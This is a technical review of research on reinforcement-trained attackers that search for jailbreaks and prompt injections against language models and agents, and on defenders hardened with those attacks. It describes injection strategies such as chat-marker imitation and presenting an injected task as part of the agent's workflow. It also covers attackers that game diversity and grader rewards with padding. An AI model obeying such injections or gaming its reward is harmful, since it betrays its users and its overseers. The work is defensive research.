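The two methods performed about equally well on HarmBench and WildGuardTest, but AdvGRPO's defender was much weaker on WildJailbreak and DAN. DAN consists of jailbreaks that people wrote and shared, in styles unlike the attacker's. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the defender was weaker because the attacks it trained against were too narrow. They stopped training once the attacker's reward levelled off, partly because they feared the defender would overfit to the attacker's few strategies.

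The explanation is plausible, but AdvGRPO did not test it by training a defender against a more varied attacker. AdvGame also differs from AdvGRPO in ways other than the variety of its attacks. Its defender answered 81% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which only look dangerous, compared with 94% for AdvGRPO's. Some of its resistance may therefore come from greater caution, though it was more willing than AdvGRPO's defender to answer a second set of harmless requests. The best support for the explanation comes from the DiveR-CT experiment, in which fine-tuning a small target on more diverse attacks made it more resistant to outside attacks.

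### Rewarding strategies instead of tokens

Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that an attacker probably needs a reward defined over strategies or meanings. Song and colleagues built one. Their attacker writes a series of prompts for a conversation, and a judge model labels the strategies in each. Let p(k) be the share of strategy k in one attempt, and q(k) its average share among the successful attempts in the GRPO group. The attempt's strategy reward is

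−Σ p(k) log q(k) − 0.3 H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the strategies within the attempt. Suppose that eight attempts succeed, seven with strategy 1 and one with strategy 2. Each attempt uses a single strategy, so H(p) is zero. The seven common attempts earn −log(7/8), or 0.13, and the rare one earns −log(1/8), or 2.08. The average over the group is 0.38 nats, which is exactly the entropy of the strategies in the group. Apart from the small correction for mixed attempts, this is an entropy bonus on strategies, so rewording an attack earns nothing.

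An attempt earns the strategy reward only if it passes a threshold for effectiveness. Without this condition, the attacker's prompts became more diverse, but its single-attempt success rate fell from 67% to 41%. Another reward, similar to the one used by Beutel and colleagues, discourages the attacker from reusing one template within a strategy. It favours prompts whose embeddings differ after the part that reflects the request is removed.

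Song and colleagues counted strategies using a list of 397 that was not used in training. For equal numbers of successful attacks, their attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as SEMA, an attacker trained only for success. This held for GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of which it had been trained against. It also succeeded against Opus 4.6 within ten attempts on 53% of HarmBench requests, compared with 24.5% for SEMA. The tests that removed one reward at a time measured embedding distance instead of counting strategies, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the strategy reward.

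In the same count, fictional framing was the most common successful strategy against GPT-5-mini, while drawing out instructions step by step was the most common against Opus 4.6. An attacker that had learned only fictional framing would have missed Opus 4.6's main weakness.

A strategy reward still can't reinforce a strategy until the attacker tries it. If all eight attempts use strategy 1, they earn the same strategy reward, and subtracting the group mean reduces it to zero for each attempt, so it provides no training signal.

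### Decision collapse

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, found an extreme case of this problem in a choice between only two options. Their attacker converses with the target and decides before each new message whether to continue or to stop because the target has already complied. When they trained it with GRPO, it began making the same decision every time within one or two updates and never recovered, which they call decision collapse. In two runs that differed only in random seed, one attacker always stopped after a single message and the other always continued to the limit.

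Average token entropy would hardly reveal the collapse. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so losing all of it lowers the average over a 100-token message by about 0.007 nats.

The untrained model was already poor at deciding whether to stop. It stopped after 35% of outright refusals and continued after 57% of replies that complied but added a disclaimer. Reversing the order of the two options in its instructions could change its stopping rate from 3.9% to 44%. Because the model barely distinguished success from failure, an update meant for one case also changed its behaviour in the other.

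Feng and colleagues tried rewarding correct decisions, penalising wasted messages and altering the advantages. Nearly everything they tried ended in collapse or close to it. Once all attempts in a group continue, none of them earns the reward for stopping, so even a large reward cannot change their advantages. Blocking the gradient on the decision token did not help either, because gradients from the other tokens still update the same network.

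Supervised learning solved the problem. The researchers first fine-tuned the attacker on conversations labelled with the right decisions. During reinforcement learning, they added a separate loss that compared each decision with the correct one, which they derived from the judge's score for the target's last reply. When stopping is right and has probability p, this loss pushes the logit for stopping up in proportion to 1 − p. At p = 0.0001 the push is 0.9999, while the entropy formula gives about 0.0009, before either is multiplied by its coefficient. The supervised loss can therefore raise the probability of an option even after the attacker has stopped sampling it.

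On a test with equal numbers of both decisions, accuracy rose from 60% with plain GRPO to 92% as the researchers gave the supervised loss more weight. Attacks also succeeded more often. Feng and colleagues did not try an entropy bonus, but it would have been a poor substitute for the supervised loss, because choosing at random gives the highest possible entropy and is right half the time, no better than always continuing.

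Supervision works here because the target's last reply determines the right decision. Nobody can label the right strategy this way when the search is meant to find strategies the developers do not know.

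## PIPETTE: whether the attacks found make agents safer

Developers have no complete list of attack strategies to check an attacker against, but they can train a defender on the attacks it finds, then test that defender with different attacks. If the attacker missed important strategies, the defender should still be vulnerable to them. Zhao and colleagues tested DiveR-CT this way on a small model, and Lee and colleagues did the same with Gemma. *PIPETTE* applies the test to agents that face prompt injections, and finds that an attacker's success rate is a weak indicator of how much its attacks help the defender.

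### More compromised tasks, no safer defender

The researchers trained PISmith and RL-Hammer attackers against each of two target models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The attackers trained on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. Each pair combines a task the user wants done with one the attacker wants done. The researchers saved every successful injection from all 250 training steps, not just those of the finished attacker.

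They then trained each target on the saved injections in one of two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to act on contaminated data as it had acted on clean data. In reinforcement training, it received a reward of 1 for completing the user's task without carrying out the injected one, and 0 otherwise.

The test used 40 other task pairs, from AgentDojo, and three attacks that the defenders had not encountered before. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the markers separating speakers in a chat. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, use a language model to rewrite an injection up to about 250 times in response to the defender's behaviour. A defender's worst-case rate is the highest of its three attack success rates.

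On Qwen3-4B, PISmith compromised 68.75% of the training pairs at least once and RL-Hammer 33.39%. On Llama the figures were 27.32% and 25.18%. PISmith also supplied more training examples for both models. Its defenders nevertheless did worse in three of the four comparisons:

| Target | Defensive training | Worst case, RL-Hammer's attacks | Worst case, PISmith's attacks | Pairs lost with PISmith's attacks |
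|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement | 27.5% | 47.5% | 8 more |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 1 fewer |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement | 25.0% | 27.5% | 1 more |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 2 more |

Each test pair counts for 2.5 points, so three of these differences are only one or two pairs. Even the eight-pair gap would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two defenders were equally robust and the results independent. The table is therefore weak evidence that PISmith's attacks make worse training data, but better evidence that compromising twice as many training pairs brought no clear benefit.

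It is unclear whether reinforcement training on either set of attacks helped Llama. Before training, the two searches succeeded on 7.5% and 17.5% of the same 40 pairs, below the worst-case success rates of 25% and 27.5% after training. The comparison is incomplete because those worst cases may come from ChatInject, which succeeded against untrained Llama on 30% of a set of 420 pairs.

All these rates come from a stress test. The researchers chose the 40 pairs from those on which a fixed attack had already succeeded against the untrained Qwen3-4B, so the rates are not estimates for agent tasks in general.

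Supervised training gave the lower worst case in every comparison, but it also made the agents less useful. Without any attack, Llama completed 40% of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks before training, 15% or 16% after supervised training, and 26% or 30% after reinforcement training. An agent that abandons more tasks has fewer chances to carry out an injection, so some of the apparent robustness may be due to the agents' reduced ability to complete tasks.

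### Letter case and irrelevant questions

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* had already described an RL-Hammer attacker that settled on one pattern, putting the same kind of polite text before and after every injected instruction. Anyone could reuse that text as a template without running the attacker. Attackers with different random seeds settled on different patterns, so training could find several strategies, but a single attacker gained nothing by using more than one.

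The designers then added rewards for variety, based on word overlap, on the similarity of words in context, on embeddings, or on the opinion of a judge model. In this selection of their results, lower similarity means more variety:

| Diversity reward | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to the judge | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
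| Word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embeddings | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Judge model | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| Word overlap and embeddings | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

Each attacker improved the measure that earned it a reward and still succeeded almost every time. But the designers read the attacks and found that they relied on the same strategy. The attacker with the word-overlap reward changed letter case and wording. The one with the embedding reward put an irrelevant question in front of the same request, much like the padding that Beutel and colleagues found. The judge model gave these padded attacks a similarity of 0.01, so a language model's similarity scores can also count padding as variety.

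RL-Hammer's basic recipe does not include these rewards, and PIPETTE does not say whether its comparison added any. The comparison may therefore have tested RL-Hammer without a diversity reward.

### Measuring strategies instead of wording

Names, addresses and account numbers make up much of an injection's text, so two injections can look different and still work the same way. To compare the strategies themselves, the researchers built a dictionary of strategies from each attacker's successful injections:

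1. A small language model reads each injection and explains how it draws the agent away from the user's task, leaving out the details of the task. An injection that combines several strategies gets several explanations.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector.
3. Sparse dictionary learning looks for 32 vectors that can rebuild all the explanations, using only a few for each.
4. A language model names and describes each of the 32 vectors, based on the explanations closest to it. The researchers then merge near-duplicates.

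The third step minimises

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α Σ|Γ|

The columns of X are the explanations, the columns of D are the dictionary's vectors, and Γ contains the weights that combine those vectors. The first term is the error in rebuilding the explanations. The second adds a penalty for every nonzero weight, so each explanation uses few vectors. The learned strategies include pretending that the user's task is already finished and presenting the injected task as an item in the agent's workflow. An explanation that blends these two can be rebuilt from their vectors, without a separate vector for the blend.

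To test whether a dictionary covers an unseen attack, the method explains the attack in the same way and finds the five dictionary entries that best reconstruct the explanation. A grader model then rates from 1 to 5 how completely those entries account for the attack. The explainability score is the average of these ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1. A reworded old attack should score near 1, and an attack that uses an unfamiliar strategy should score near 0.

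The grader's rules make the score stricter than it sounds. Suppose the grader divides an attack into three critical parts and finds two of them in the dictionary. Matching two thirds of the parts gives a rating of 2, but the missing critical part lowers it to 1, so the attack scores 0, the same as one that shares nothing with the dictionary.

The researchers rebuilt each attacker's dictionary every 25 training steps and scored how well it explained unseen attacks, using ChatInject's injections. The score should keep rising if the dictionary keeps gaining relevant strategies. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, while PISmith's stagnated or drifted down after the first two rebuilds. The researchers' own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama.

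The plateaus fit the idea that the older attackers kept reusing a few strategies, but PISmith's decline reveals a weakness in the measure. Each dictionary drew on everything the attacker had found so far, so the decline cannot mean that strategies were lost. The researchers suggest that repeated strategies came to dominate the rebuilding error, which would leave rarer ones with no vector of their own. A low score can therefore mean that an attacker found a strategy but rarely used it. The test also covers only one family of unseen attacks.

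### Paying for strategies the dictionary lacks

PIPETTE-Red adds a coverage reward to the usual reward for success. For each attempt it is

coverage reward = success × (1 − explainability score)

where success is 1 or 0. A failed attempt earns nothing, however unusual it is, so the attacker gains nothing from strange text that does not work. Song and colleagues attached a similar condition to their strategy reward.

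The training algorithm computes separate advantages for success and coverage within each group, then adds them with weights of 1 and 0.5. This example leaves out a small reward for correct formatting. Suppose three of six attempts succeed, two with a familiar strategy and one with a new strategy, and the new one earns a higher coverage reward than the other five, which all earn the same. The new success gets an advantage of 1 + 0.5 × 2.24, or 2.12. The familiar successes get 1 − 0.5 × 0.45, or 0.78, and the failures get −1.22. If all six attempts succeed, ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal, but with the coverage reward a lone new strategy still gets an advantage of 1.12.

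PIPETTE-Red rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps, keeping the earlier explanations and adding those of new attacks that scored below 0.5. With 72 attempts per step, the attacker can repeat a newly found strategy at most 1,800 times before the dictionary should include it and the extra reward should disappear. Because the old explanations remain, returning to an earlier strategy should not bring the extra reward back.

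The attacker also keeps PISmith's adaptive entropy bonus. The bonus keeps a group's attempts from becoming identical, but AdvGRPO's results suggested that token entropy can come from wording as easily as from strategy. The coverage reward then favours the attempts whose strategy is new. The researchers did not train a version without the bonus, so nobody knows how much PIPETTE-Red depends on it.

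### What the wider range of attacks contributed

The fairest test of PIPETTE-Red's attacks keeps the defensive training the same and changes only the data:

| Target | Defensive training | Worst case, better of the two older attackers | Worst case, PIPETTE-Red's attacks | Clean tasks completed, PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement | 27.5% | 20.0% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised | 12.5% | 2.5% | 58.8% |
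| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement | 25.0% | 10.0% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 15.0% | 5.0% | 29.9% |

Defenders trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks were the most robust in all four settings, by three to six test pairs. Three of them also completed more clean tasks than the defenders trained on either older set, and the fourth completed only one fewer than the PISmith-trained defender, so the added robustness did not come from giving up on more tasks.

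The coverage reward is a plausible cause, but PIPETTE-Red differs from RL-Hammer and PISmith in other ways. It trained on 12 task pairs per step, while the two older attackers trained on four each. Over 250 steps, that is 3,000 visits to the 560 pairs for PIPETTE-Red and 1,000 for each older attacker, so PIPETTE-Red had more chances to compromise each pair and trained on a wider mix of tasks. It compromised 70.5% of the pairs on Qwen3-4B and 41.1% on Llama, the highest rates of the three. It also began with supervised training on some of AgentDojo's simpler attacks, which the researchers left out of the final test.

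Running PIPETTE-Red without the coverage reward, but with everything else unchanged, would settle the matter. The paper includes no such run, and it acknowledges that it has not established narrow strategy coverage as the only reason successful attackers can train weak defenders.

### What the new defensive training contributed

The complete method replaces ordinary defensive training with PIPETTE-Blue, which makes two changes to reinforcement training. First, a judge model rewards the agent for checking in its reasoning, before it acts, whether the latest tool output contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's request.

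The second change gives feedback on single tokens. An agent that obeys an injection and one that stops halfway through the user's task both earn 0, although they made different mistakes. PIPETTE-Blue therefore computes the probability of each token the agent wrote under two extra prompts, one telling it to ignore the injection and the other telling it to obey. The token's reward is

log(probability when told to ignore / probability when told to obey)

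If a token has a probability of 0.6 under the first prompt and 0.2 under the second, its reward is log 3, or about 1.1. With a weight of 0.1, that adds 0.11 to the token's advantage, before an adjustment for the batch average. A token that is more likely when the model obeys gets a negative reward. The deployed agent runs without either prompt.

On Qwen3-4B, the researchers added these changes one at a time, always training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks:

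| Version | ChatInject success | User tasks completed under attack | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement training | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With the checks and token rewards | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

Ordinary training accounts for nearly all of the fall in ChatInject's success. PIPETTE-Blue mainly restores usefulness, although the rise from 59.8% to 64.9% on clean tasks is only five tasks out of 97. But ChatInject is an easy test. The defender in the second row resisted it 96% of the time, yet the worst-case attack success rate on the 40 harder pairs was 20%. The paper gives no search results for the complete method on Qwen3-4B. On Llama, the more successful of the two searches beat the complete method 2.5% of the time, compared with a worst case of 10% after ordinary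 reinforcement training on the same attacks.

The researchers also compared the complete method with earlier trained defences on three models:

| Model and defence | TAP success | Genetic search success | User tasks completed under genetic search | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 7.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 29.9% |
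| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 30.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no defence | 40.0% | 70.0% | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, built-in defence | 50.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 82.5% | 49.5% |

PIPETTE had the lowest attack success rate on every model and kept the agents about as useful on clean tasks as they were before training. Testing only with fixed attacks would have hidden most of its advantage over SecOPD, because on AgentDojo those attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on average against either defence.

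Both searches used a 4-billion-parameter attacker model, and neither had instructions for exploiting PIPETTE's checks. SecOPD shows how much a better attacker can matter. It held up well against PISmith, but on another benchmark it did not hold up well against the attacker trained on a series of harder targets. PIPETTE did not test its finished defenders against a trained attacker.

They also ran only one round, in which the attacker faced only the original model. A second round, against the hardened model, could reveal faults that the defensive training introduced. The researchers expect this to be difficult, because an attacker that starts from the original model may succeed too rarely against the hardened one to learn. PISmith was designed to solve this problem.

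### How far to trust the graders

PIPETTE-Red uses two language models to identify new strategies. One with 1.7 billion parameters writes the explanations, and one with 14 billion grades them. Nobody has compared the grades with human judgements. If the smaller model describes an old strategy in an unusual way, the attacker earns the coverage reward without finding a new one, and training will favour any wording that produces such descriptions. Similarly, RL-Hammer's attacker changed the judge's verdict by adding irrelevant questions. The grader's strict rules increase this risk because an attack that is two thirds familiar can earn the full reward.

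The scores of 0.60 and 0.77 came from the same kind of grading. They measure how well PIPETTE-Red's attacks explain ChatInject, which the attacker could not directly influence, but they still depend on what the grader counts as a strategy.

The defenders' results are more trustworthy because AgentDojo checks mechanically whether the agent carried out the injected task. An attacker that had only learned to score well with the grader would probably not produce better defenders. This is a strong reason to judge attackers by the defenders trained against them. However, the test takes a lot of compute, since each attacker needs its own defensive training run, followed by hundreds of attack attempts on every test pair.

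### Trained attackers at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies already use trained attackers to harden their products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to target the agent in the company's web browser. The attacker could try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise the injection before submitting it. In one case, a malicious email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. After the attacker found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained the agent to resist them and released the new version to all users of the browser.

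OpenAI's later attacker, GPT-Red, also tended to collapse at first. According to *GPT-Red*, attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies, even when the defender was learning too. OpenAI then trained against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack worked on all of them. In one run with nine fixed defenders, attacks that succeeded against one did not always succeed against the other eight. This approach needs no measure of diversity that the attacker could game, but it does not reward finding a second strategy against the same defender. The paper does not count the attacker's strategies.

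Other remedies for collapse also change the training set-up rather than the entropy term. In *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Jia, Zhang and colleagues sometimes gave their attacker a randomly chosen strategy from a stored pool. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) describes an attacker and an agent that train together over many rounds. The agent practises against all earlier versions of the attacker so that it does not forget old attacks while learning to resist new ones.

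OpenAI also compared attackers by how robust the defenders trained against them were. In a smaller experiment, it trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: one that did not learn, one that did not learn but could test its attacks first, and one that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker was the most robust to direct prompt injections held out from training.

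For GPT-5.6, OpenAI trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the stronger half. It also held out whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks. After training, robustness on these held-out tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. OpenAI's web page on *GPT-Red* gives a much better figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, a failure rate of 0.05% on GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. It also reports no loss of general abilities and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests. All these tests are OpenAI's own, and many use attacks from the same attacker that supplied the training data. The attacker trained on a series of harder targets came from outside OpenAI, and it often succeeded against Terra, another GPT-5.6 model.

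Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that it trains Claude by reinforcement learning on simulated web pages that contain prompt injections. Its test attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, 8.0% of attacks succeeded on the model alone and 1.4% succeeded once Anthropic added its improved safeguards, which include classifiers that scan incoming text. In this test, safeguards outside the model stopped most of the attacks that training had not.

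By July 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection. On the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder. In browser use the rate was zero, but only with a product setting that scans incoming data and blocks dangerous actions.

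The two companies differ on whether automated attackers can replace people. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that human experts consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human participants. Both can be right, because an attacker can succeed often without being creative. OpenAI also notes in its paper that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. Neither company treats one round of hardening as enough. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many requests, and it planned to continue automated red-teaming for as long as the models are in use.
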